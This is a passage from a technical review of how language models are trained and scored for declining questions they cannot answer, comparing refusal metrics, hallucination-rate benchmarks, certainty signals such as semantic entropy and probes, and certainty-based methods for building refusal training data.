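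This makes THS unsuitable for comparing models with different starting points. If X had been trained from a model that got 80 questions right and 20 wrong, its 50 right and 10 wrong answers would have scored 10 instead of 35. THS works better for comparing several ways of training one model on one set of questions, which is how Zhu and colleagues use it. Every method then gets the same penalty for a wrong answer, though that penalty may still be wrong for a particular use.

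THS and the honesty score are more similar than the dispute between their inventors suggests. If training changes which questions the model refuses but never makes a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, THS equals C₁ × (2 × honesty score − 1), so the two scores always rank the trained models in the same order. They can rank models differently only if training also changes whether some answers are right, as it does in M1 and M2.

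THS also reflects those changes, so it measures more than refusal. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, LLaMA3-8B refused no MMLU questions but scored 8.0 because its accuracy had risen to 69.5%. On the science exam questions of ARC-Challenge, the same model also refused nothing but scored −1.3 because its accuracy had fallen slightly. Refusals did not cause that negative score, although Zhu and colleagues describe a negative score as a sign of severe over-refusal. Readers need the shares of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and refused, as well as the score, to distinguish over-refusal from a loss of accuracy.

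### Distance from a perfect model

Tjandra and colleagues designed the accuracy-engagement distance (AED) to penalise a model for refusing nearly everything. It measures how far a model is from one that answers every question correctly. If a model gets C questions right and W wrong out of D, then:

AED = √[(W² + (D − C)²) / (2D²)]

The ideal AED is 0, and a model that answers every question wrongly scores 1. The paper's text reverses these values, but the formula is clear. In the example with 2,500 questions, the model that answers everything scores 0.30 and the one that answers only ten scores 0.71, so AED penalizes over-refusal as intended.

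It also reverses the order of X and Y. Y now ranks higher because its AED is lower (0.346 versus 0.361), even though it gives two and a half times as many wrong answers as X.

The reason lies in the squares. Turning a refusal into a right answer reduces (D − C)² by about 2(D − C), while turning it into a wrong answer increases W² by about 2W. The two effects balance when the chance of being right is

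W / (W + D − C).

D − C is the number of wrong answers plus the number of refusals. The required chance is therefore never above 50%, and it falls as refusals rise. X, with 10 wrong answers and 40 refusals, would improve its AED by answering any question on which it had more than about a 17% chance of being right. For Y, the figure is about 37%.

In the extreme case, where a model has refused all of 2,500 questions, the first few errors barely worsen its AED. Answering one question improves its expected AED if the chance of being right is above about 1 in 5,000. A blind guess at somebody's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance, well above that threshold. AED would thus reward the kind of answer that refusal training is supposed to prevent.

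The choice of score also affects which models researchers select. Tjandra and colleagues trained a model at each of nine certainty thresholds and kept the one with the lowest AED on validation questions. A score that penalized errors more heavily might have led them to choose a model that refuses more.

### Precision and recall for answers and refusals

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, return to the question-by-question table. They treat answering and refusing as separate tasks and give each an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

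For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions that it answers correctly. For refusing, precision is the share of refusals that are responses to unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions that it refuses. Answering and refusing each have an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The final score, F1_rel, is the harmonic mean of the two F1 scores. X scores 0.79 and Y scores 0.62. Unlike the honesty score, F1_rel is 0 both for a model that always refuses and for one that never does.

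The penalty for an error is hard to see in the formula, but we can calculate it for a given model. Suppose X is deciding whether to answer one more question, and would be right if the question were known and wrong if it were not. Wrongly refusing a known question would reduce its score by 0.010, and wrongly answering an unknown one would reduce it by 0.012. Answering is therefore the better choice if the chance that the question is known is above about 54%. Y has made few correct refusals, so losing one matters more, and the required chance is about 70%. Under AED, the required chance is also higher for Y than for X, but it is never more than 50%.

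F1_rel has a gap that we would expect from Zhu and colleagues' objection. An and Xu's table has no cell for questions that the initial model got wrong and the trained model gets right. Such questions are not always rare. When An and Xu trained Llama 3 8B with their own method, its accuracy on ParaRel rose from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least 10.6% of the test questions must have been of this kind.

An and Xu proposed F1_rel partly to replace an earlier measure, the Reliability Score, which can reward guessing. On a test made entirely of unanswerable questions, the Reliability Score is 0 for a model that refuses them all and 0.25 for one that refuses half and answers the rest wrongly. The criticism is right, but F1_rel is not designed for this test either. With no known questions, it is undefined for the model that refuses everything and 0 for the one that guesses. An and Xu get sensible results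 only by dropping the answering half of F1_rel and using the refusal half alone.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

All these scores depend on both how well a model can identify which of its answers are likely to be right and how cautious it is. X and Y might differ only in caution. X answers 60 questions and Y answers 83, so Y's coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 23 points higher. Y also gives 8 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. If Y refused the 23 questions on which its confidence was lowest, and 15 of its answers to them were wrong, its results would match X's exactly. If more than 15 were wrong, Y would be better than X at identifying which of its answers are likely to be right, regardless of the other scores.

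In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested whether refusal examples chosen by certainty work as well as those chosen by correctness. For each model, they adjusted the share of training questions that the certainty-based method gave a refusal as the target, until coverage roughly matched that of the correctness-based method. They then compared the share of answers that were wrong. A language model from a different family judged the answers.

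Comparing two models at matched coverage is fairer than applying any single score to models with different coverage, but it has practical problems. Asaria and colleagues could match coverage only approximately, and they note that the gap may have favoured their own method. Low coverage also leaves few answers to compare. One of their models answered only about 56 of 700 test questions (8%), so a few lucky or unlucky answers could change its error rate by several percentage points.

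A risk-coverage curve extends the comparison to every level of coverage. The researcher ranks the answers by certainty and plots the share that are wrong as the model answers more of the questions. A good ranking keeps the curve low until coverage is high. The area under the curve summarises it, and a smaller area is better.

A model trained to refuse gives only one point on such a curve, because it either answers a question or doesn't. To calculate the area under the curve, Asaria and colleagues used the initial model's certainty, measured before training. The result therefore describes the signal used to choose the training examples, and is little evidence of how well the trained model learned from it. The area also weights all levels of coverage equally, including those a developer would never use, so a method with a smaller area can still be worse at the levels a developer would use.

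### Stating the price of an error

Comparing models at equal coverage can show which one better judges its own answers, but not how cautious a model should be. The scores rank X and Y differently because they reward different levels of caution. The last two columns of the table give the probability of being right above which answering another question would raise each model's score.

| Score | X | Y | Chance needed, X | Chance needed, Y |
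|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on answered questions | 83% | 70% | 83% | 70% |
| Honesty score | 0.81 | 0.66 | 61% | 62% |
| THS | 35 | 20.5 | 60% | 60% |
| F1_rel | 0.79 | 0.62 | 54% | 70% |
| AED (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.346 | 17% | 37% |

Y gives 23 more answers than X, with 8 more right and 15 more wrong, a success rate of 35%. Four of the scores count extra answers as an improvement only if they have a more than 50% chance of being right, so they rank X higher. Under AED, the required chance rises from 17% at X to 37% at Y, so most of the extra answers count as an improvement. More testing would not resolve this difference, because all the scores use the same results. Ranking the models requires deciding whether an answer with a 35% chance of being right is worth giving.

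Kalai and colleagues propose making that decision openly. The tester chooses a threshold t and tells the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above t. A right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected value of answering, p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), is above zero exactly when p is above t, so a model that wants points should follow the instruction. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and at t = 0.9 it costs nine. (For t = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the rule gives 3.)

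Applied to the invented example, the rule gives the following points:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Initial model | X | Y | Always refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 33 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 20 | −17 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −40 | −167 | 0 |

Each of the four scores highest at some threshold. The initial model does so when errors carry no penalty, as in most benchmarks. Y scores highest at 0.25, and X at 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.9, even X makes too many mistakes, and refusing every question scores higher. X overtakes Y at a threshold of about 0.35, which is the share of Y's extra answers that are correct.

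THS is a special case of this rule. If the initial model always answers, the THS penalty C₁/W₁ equals t/(1 − t), where t is that model's accuracy. In effect, Zhu and colleagues set the threshold at 67% for one experiment and 29% for another without saying so.

The rule does not specify which threshold to use. Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm from a wrong answer, but that this harm varies too much between uses and users for a general test to capture. They argue that even an arbitrary threshold allows fair grading if it is given to the model in advance, and they compare this to exams that announce a penalty for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did.

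They also want the thresholds in the main benchmarks rather than in special hallucination tests. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for a refusal. Training a model to refuse will usually lower its scores on those nine.

Stating the threshold in the prompt also changes what counts as a good model, because one model could then answer freely when the user wants a best guess and refuse more often when mistakes would be serious. X and Y refuse the same questions whatever the user wants. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticizes training methods with a fixed penalty for errors because they build in one attitude to risk.

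### Under-refusal in current models

Calculating the honesty score, THS or F1_rel requires results from the initial model, before refusal training. An and Xu list this as a limitation of their score. Outsiders can't apply any of the three metrics to a commercial model unless the company releases that initial version, so public comparisons rely on the final model's replies.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not fully correct (wrong answers, partly correct answers and refusals). It measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the answer. In the invented example, the rate is 20% for X (10 of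 50) and 60% for Y (25 of 42).

The leading models differ at least as much. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version of the test, gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, but that can hardly explain so wide a gap. Under-refusal is therefore still common in some of the most capable models, but it is not inevitable.

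The rate doesn't measure over-refusal. A model that refused every question would score 0%. A model also improves its rate by refusing questions it could have answered, because each refusal adds to the denominator without adding a wrong answer. If X refused the 50 questions it now gets right, its rate would fall from 20% to 10%. Very small models can also do well. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. Its name indicates about a billion parameters, far too few to store as many facts as a leading model.

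A low rate is therefore good only when accuracy is also high. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it answers about 12% of questions wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. The model thus guesses more often than not when it lacks the answer, but there are relatively few such questions.

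In Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, accuracy on this test contributes 10% of the index and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model that refused every question would earn the full 5%, a third of the credit available for the test.

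## Certainty signals and how they are computed

A developer without an answer key can measure the initial model's certainty from the token probabilities of a single answer or from the agreement between several answers. Researchers usually judge such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means the signal ranks every right answer above every wrong one, while 0.5 is no better than chance.

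### Signals from one answer

The cheapest signal uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. For an answer with m tokens, t₁ to tₘ:

mean log-probability = (1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the natural logarithms of those probabilities are −0.11 and −0.92. Their mean is −0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6 per token. Asaria and colleagues computed this mean log-probability for six models with one to eight billion parameters and found AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.86.

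Taking the mean keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that this has little theoretical justification, and that a long answer to a trivia question may be a sign of doubt. The mean can also hide a single doubtful word in a sentence. A one-token name with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.3 on its own. If it ends a sentence whose seven other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the score rises to 0.85, although the name's probability is still 0.3.

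In a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the model assigns a probability to every option in one step. Zhu and colleagues measure certainty there as negative entropy, summed over the options a:

certainty = Σ p(a) log p(a)

Their paper prints the formula with an extra minus sign, but the range it gives, −log 4 to 0 for four options, is correct only without it. The score is 0 when one option has all the probability and −1.39 when four options are equally likely. If one option has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is −0.17.

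This signal partly reflects how the question is laid out. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of the options affected GPT-4o's accuracy and confidence. The model's raw probabilities were also much too extreme, and matched its accuracy only after a strong correction. A cut-off that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another.

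### Signals from repeated answers

An open question has no fixed list of options. The usual solution is to sample several answers, often ten, and treat their frequencies as probabilities. Zhang and colleagues do this in R-Tuning-U, the version of R-Tuning that needs no key. If the string u appears c(u) times among M answers, then:

string entropy = −Σ (c(u)/M) log (c(u)/M)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten identical answers give 0 nats, and ten different ones give log 10, or 2.30 nats.

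String entropy works for answers of a word or two but fails on sentences because it counts different wordings of the same answer as different answers. If a model replies "Paris" five times and "The capital of France is Paris" five times, the string entropy is 0.69 nats, although every reply names the same city. Ten differently worded sentences that all name Paris give 2.30 nats, the same as ten answers that name different cities.

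For open questions, Zhu and colleagues use a small separate model, a sentence encoder, to turn each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Certainty is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the N answers:

certainty = [1 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ cos(E(aⱼ), E(aₖ)), for j ≠ k

Paraphrases now raise the score, but so do answers that look similar but contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen et al., 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib. The model sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. An encoder would probably give the two names similar embeddings, so the certainty score would be high.

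Semantic entropy avoids both problems by grouping the answers by meaning before it measures their spread. The method, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question several times by random draws.
2. A second model, trained to judge entailment, takes two answers and decides whether the first implies the second. It then tests the reverse. Two answers join the same group only if each implies the other.
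3. A program adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group C and computes the entropy over the groups.

semantic entropy = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

The entailment model takes each answer together with the question as input, because a short answer may not make a claim by itself. The word "Paris" alone does not imply that Paris is the capital of France, but as replies to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" imply each other.

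In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings and 0.33 nats over the two meanings.

A simpler version replaces p(C) with the share of sampled answers in each group, so it also works when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities. Tjandra and colleagues use this version to build training data, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performed about as well as the original. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping.

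The two-way test can be too strict. Llama 2 Chat 70B sometimes dated the launch of a television service to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. The entailment model also makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found that it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA.

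All the sampling methods assume that an unsure model will vary its answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) warns that this assumption is a particular problem for models trained by reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on fewer outputs. After that training, a model may repeat a guess that it would have varied before.

### Self-reports, probes and costs

A developer can also ask the model how confident it is. One method, P(True), shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it assigns to the reply "True". Another asks for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tests in which these self-reports performed near chance, while probes scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on the same questions.

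A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, to predict whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires an answer key to label examples as right or wrong, so it is not a pure measure of certainty. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe did worse on questions from a different source.

| Signal | Model calls per question | Other requirements |
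|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Negative entropy over options | 1 (a single token) | Token probabilities |
| String entropy | 10 | None |
| Average similarity of embeddings | 10 | A sentence encoder |
| Semantic entropy | 10 | An entailment model |
| Self-reported confidence | 2 | None |
| Probe | 1 | Activations, and an answer key for training |

The sampling methods usually need an eleventh call, because developers take the training target from a separate answer sampled with little randomness. Computing semantic entropy for ten answers can involve comparing 45 pairs, but the entailment model is small, and each new answer has to be compared with only one member of each group. Long texts require far more computation. To check biographies, Farquhar and colleagues split each one into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new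 answers to every question.

### Four questions, two selections

Suppose a model answers each of four questions ten times. Each answer is one or two words long, so string entropy and semantic entropy are the same. The developer marks a question for refusal if its correctness is below 0.5 or, alternatively, if its entropy is above 1 nat.

| Question | Ten answers | Correctness | Entropy | Target by correctness | Target by certainty |
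|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Right ten times | 1.0 | 0 | Answer | Answer |
| Q2 | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0 | Refusal | Answer |
| Q3 | Right six times, four different wrong answers | 0.6 | 1.23 | Answer | Refusal |
| Q4 | Right twice, eight different wrong answers | 0.2 | 2.16 | Refusal | Refusal |

For Q3, the right answer contributes −0.6 × log 0.6 = 0.31 nats, and each of the four wrong ones contributes −0.1 × log 0.1 = 0.23, for a total of 1.23 nats.

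The two methods disagree about Q2 and Q3. For Q2, selecting by certainty does more harm than missing a refusal. Without an answer key, the developer can only use the model's own answer as the target, so training reinforces the error.

If the entropy cut-off were raised to 1.5 nats, Q3 would no longer be refused, but Q4 still would be. Tjandra and colleagues used nine cut-offs, from 0.25 to 2.25 nats. With ten samples, the lowest cut-off leads to refusal if even one answer differs from the rest, and the highest only if all ten answers are different. No cut-off separates Q1 from Q2. Entropy also does not depend on which answer is right. If the answer that appeared six times in Q3 were wrong and one of the others were right, correctness would fall to 0.1, but the entropy would still be 1.23.

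Embedding similarity would rank the four questions in the same order, but the size of the gaps between their scores would depend on the encoder. If different answers have an average similarity of 0.5, Q3 scores 0.67 and Q4 scores 0.51. If the answers are all dates and their average similarity is 0.8, the scores are 0.87 and 0.80, which makes a fixed cut-off much harder to choose.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

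These formulas might measure something that plays no part in a model's behaviour. Refusal training would then have to create a link between certainty and refusal from nothing. In their causal study, Kumaran and colleagues looked for such a link in models that they had not trained to refuse. They used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each, and tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. (They left out Llama 3.1 70B because it refused only 4% of the questions.)

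The researchers first recorded each model's confidence on four-option questions, with no option to refuse. They then asked the same questions with refusal as a fifth option and warned the models that some questions might have no right answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o refused 56.6% of the questions. For each increase of 0.1 in its earlier confidence, its chance of refusing fell by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted refusal far better than the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text.

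Even so, confidence alone predicted refusal only modestly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. The refusals were also poorly targeted, removing more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o's right answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%, while its wrong answers fell from 36.3% to 13.4%, though some of the lost right answers must have been lucky guesses.

To test whether confidence affects refusals, the researchers changed Gemma's activations directly. They subtracted its average activations on 25 low-confidence questions from its average activations on 25 high-confidence questions. Without intervention, Gemma refused 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activations reduced refusals to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised them to 66.5%. The researchers estimated statistically that 67% of the effect came from a shift of confidence between refusing and answering,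 and 26% from a change in how much confidence the model required.

This result is less direct than it looks, because the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing the model's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in the refusal option. The intervention may therefore have pushed the model towards answering without making it much surer of any answer. The 67% figure has a similar weakness. "Confidence in refusing" is the probability of choosing the refusal option, so a rise in it is almost the same thing as more refusals.

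In a final experiment, the researchers avoided this difficulty by telling the models to refuse if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o refused more as the threshold rose, and the confidence recorded at the start still predicted which questions it refused. But it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it refused half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Gemma's refusals hardly changed with the threshold until the researchers reworded the prompt.

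The experiments make it likely that models use something like confidence when they decide whether to refuse, at least on multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. Self-reported confidence also helped predict refusals in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for answer probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

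Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced where these self-reports come from in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* In Gemma 3 27B, information about the model's confidence appeared in the activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed any request for a rating. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a question on which the model had low confidence, its reported confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the self-reports, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break.

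### Confidently wrong answers

Q1 and Q2 have the same entropy because the formula uses only how often the answers agree. Log-probability has the same limitation. If a model gives a true answer and a false one the same token probabilities, both get the same score, and any cut-off that keeps one keeps the other. A better formula cannot solve this because its input lacks the information that separates the two answers.

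In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well several signals separated right answers from consistent errors and from errors that varied. They counted an error as consistent if fifteen sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Consistent errors |
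|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Token probabilities | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Probe trained on other questions from TriviaQA | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Among the signals in the table that need no answer key, semantic entropy is the best at detecting errors that vary across samples and the worst at detecting consistent ones. On the three other models in the study, its AUROC for consistent errors on TriviaQA was about 0.44, which is worse than chance. This can happen because a consistent error has an entropy at or near 0, while some correct answers are sampled alongside a few wrong ones, which raises their entropy.

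Semantic entropy would miss a greater share of errors in larger models. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied became much rarer as size increased, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more so.

A model can catch some of these errors when asked to check its answer. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B its own answers to 7,227 trivia questions and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right answers, but also 68% of the wrong ones.

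Among the wrong answers, log-probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). Self-reported confidence did much better (0.74), and a probe on the activations after the answer reached 0.96. According to the researchers, the model picked each answer because it was the most probable, so the answer's probability cannot show that the model would favour a different one on reflection. Log-probability was about as good as self-reports at separating right answers from wrong ones overall (0.76 and 0.74), so its weakness is specific to errors that the model can recognise afterwards.

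Allowing models to refuse can also expose some errors that they otherwise repeat with confidence. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked two models the same questions with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. In 36% of the cases where the original answer was wrong, every other attempt also gave a confident wrong answer. This fell to 4% when an added instruction allowed "I don't know". However, one expression of doubt among many attempts was enough to remove a question from this group, so the models would not necessarily have refused when asked once. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed an average of 50% of the remaining errors, though results varied widely between detectors.

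High confidence is also an unreliable sign of correctness in recent models. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested two GPT-6 models as judges of whether a text contained hallucinations, and more of their wrong verdicts fell in the highest confidence band than in any other.

Outside evidence can reveal errors that these signals miss. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about scientists that it often got wrong with high confidence. Detectors based on uncertainty scored only 0.53 to 0.58, but errors were much easier to find with access to the scientists' profiles. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also recommends comparison with external evidence when a model has learned something false.

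An answer key provides this kind of evidence for the training questions, though it can also be wrong, for instance when it lists only one of several valid answers. The key helps directly only during training. When a user asks a new question, the model must rely on whatever traces in its activations distinguish a false belief from knowledge. The probe's score of 0.79 on consistent errors suggests that such traces exist. A probe trained on science questions scored 0.74 on the same trivia errors, so the signal is weaker when the questions change.

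## Refusal data built from certainty alone

A developer can choose refusal examples by the model's certainty, without marking any answer right or wrong. Doing without an answer key altogether is harder, because the developer may also use one to supply the answers the model learns to give, to help set the certainty cut-off, or to choose which of several trained models to keep.

Four methods select questions by certainty. One is R-Tuning-U, from the R-Tuning paper by Zhang and colleagues. *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the least probable token in a single answer. Tjandra and colleagues use semantic entropy, and Asaria and colleagues use the mean log-probability.

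| Method | Signal | Uncertain questions | Target if certain | Target if uncertain | Remaining use of an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning-U (Zhang and colleagues) | String entropy of ten answers | The half with the highest entropy | True answer, then "I am sure" | True answer, then "I am unsure" | Every target |
| Chen and colleagues | Lowest token probability in one answer | The lowest 10% (only the top 20% count as certain) | The model's own answer | "Unknow" | None in training |
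| Tjandra and colleagues | Semantic entropy of ten answers | Those above a cut-off of 0.25 to 2.25 nats | The model's own answer | "I don't know the answer" | Choosing the cut-off |
| Asaria and colleagues | Mean log-probability of one answer | A share adjusted for each model | An answer | "I'm not sure" | Matching coverage to a model trained with a key |

### R-Tuning-U

R-Tuning-U trains the model in the same way as R-Tuning but sorts the training questions differently. It has the initial model answer each question ten times and ranks the questions by the string entropy of the answers. It then adds "I am unsure" to the end of the training target for the half with the highest entropy and "I am sure" for the rest.

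Zhang and colleagues say the method has the advantage of needing no labels for the uncertain questions. But in the training data they describe, the true answer comes before the phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty, so a developer needs the correct answer to every question. Their experiments therefore test certainty as a way of sorting questions, but not how well the method would work without labelled data.

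Marking exactly half the questions as uncertain is also crude. OpenLLaMA-3B answered only 21% of the in-domain MMLU test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, it was wrong on at least 29 of every 50 that it was trained to express certainty about. A model that answered 90% correctly would be trained to express uncertainty about many questions it got right, at least 40 of every 50 in the uncertain half. Average precision, the score in these experiments, can hide both problems because it depends only on the order of the answers.

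By that score, R-Tuning-U did better than R-Tuning in eight of twelve comparisons, including all six on ParaRel, but did worse in four of the six on MMLU. The table gives average precision for LLaMA-13B, with two versions of ordinary fine-tuning for comparison.

| Test questions | R-Tuning-U | R-Tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, ten answers per test question | Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer per test question |
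|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, in-domain | 95.39 | 94.44 | 89.40 | 94.00 |
| ParaRel, out-of-domain | 80.87 | 77.30 | 69.12 | 64.12 |
| MMLU, in-domain | 66.00 | 68.87 | 58.69 | 51.93 |
| MMLU, out-of-domain | 72.66 | 77.41 | 70.09 | 67.38 |

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the losses on MMLU. One possible reason is that a weak model may favour a particular letter when it can't answer a multiple-choice question. If it repeats the same wrong letter, R-Tuning-U counts the answer as certain, while R-Tuning checks it against the answer key and finds the error.

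The ten-answer column shows the results of a method that doesn't train on certainty. A developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, asks it every test question ten times, takes the most common answer, and uses that answer's share of the ten as the confidence. R-Tuning-U beat this method in all twelve comparisons, by 0.3 to 16 points, even though it needs only one answer per test question. Its confidence also matched its accuracy better. For LLaMA-13B on in-domain ParaRel questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points with R-Tuning-U and 23 with the ten-answer method.

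Zhang and colleagues call this surprising, since a signal measured on the test question should be more accurate than one learned from other questions. They suggest that learning to predict "sure" or "unsure" changes the model's internal states in a way that also helps it answer easy questions. Part of the gap has simpler explanations. Ten answers give at most ten levels of confidence, so many test questions tie, whereas R-Tuning-U ranks them by a continuous probability. R-Tuning-U also answered more questions correctly (48.4% against 40.8% for LLaMA-13B on out-of-domain ParaRel questions), and average precision rises with accuracy.

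The ten-answer method was also a weak baseline. In eight of the twelve comparisons, ranking the ordinary model's answers by the probability of a single answer worked better than asking it ten times. R-Tuning-U still did better than the single-answer ranking in ten of the twelve, but its lead on in-domain ParaRel questions was only 0.4 to 1.4 points.

### The least probable token

Chen and colleagues build their training data without an answer key. Their model gives its most probable answer to each question in the TriviaQA training set, and the certainty score is the lowest probability of any token in that answer. One improbable token is therefore enough to give an answer a low score, whereas in a mean the more probable tokens could offset it.

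They set two cut-offs, 0.4 and 0.99, but so many questions passed that they kept only the 10% with the lowest scores and the 20% with the highest for training, about 23,000 questions in all. When asked for New Zealand's largest city, for example, the model answered "Auckland" with a score of 1.0, so that answer became the target. When asked for the winner of the 2013 Grand National, it answered "Numbersixvalor" with a score of 0.07, so the target became "Unknow", the paper's spelling of the refusal.

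Chen and colleagues train the model on three forms of each question: whether it knows the answer, the question itself, and whether it is sure of its answer. They add a penalty when the probabilities of the matching replies ("Yes", the answer and "Sure") differ. They train only the attention layers, because earlier research suggests that models store facts mainly in other layers.

They compared this with training on refusals chosen by correctness, using two Llama 2 Chat models. Their score averages the percentage of known questions that the trained model still answers correctly and the percentage of unknown questions that it refuses or now answers correctly. An untrained model that answers everything scores 50, as it would on the honesty score. The last column of the table shows the results without training, when a program discards every answer whose lowest token probability falls below a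 cut-off.

| Model and test questions | Trained on certainty | Trained on correctness | Cut-off without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA (in-domain) | 75.0 | 79.4 | 74.0 |
| 7B, Natural Questions | 70.1 | 66.6 | 62.4 |
| 7B, PopQA | 77.0 | 73.2 | 73.5 |
| 13B, TriviaQA (in-domain) | 73.3 | 82.0 | 68.1 |
| 13B, Natural Questions | 69.2 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| 13B, PopQA | 76.4 | 73.6 | 70.9 |

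On questions like those in training, the answer key clearly helped. The model trained on correctness kept more of its right answers and gave fewer wrong answers to unknown questions, so a difference in caution cannot explain the result. On the other two collections, the model trained on certainty did better in three comparisons and tied in the fourth. Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own signals generalises better, which fits three of these four results.

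The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the signal, though, because only the certainty method used the three forms of each question and the penalty for inconsistent replies. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the 7B model's score fell to 69.2 on Natural Questions and 74.8 on PopQA. It still scored higher than the model trained on correctness, but its lead on PopQA shrank from 3.8 points to 1.6. The penalty had a larger effect on consistency, raising agreement between the model's replies to different wordings of a TriviaQA question from 46% to 92%.

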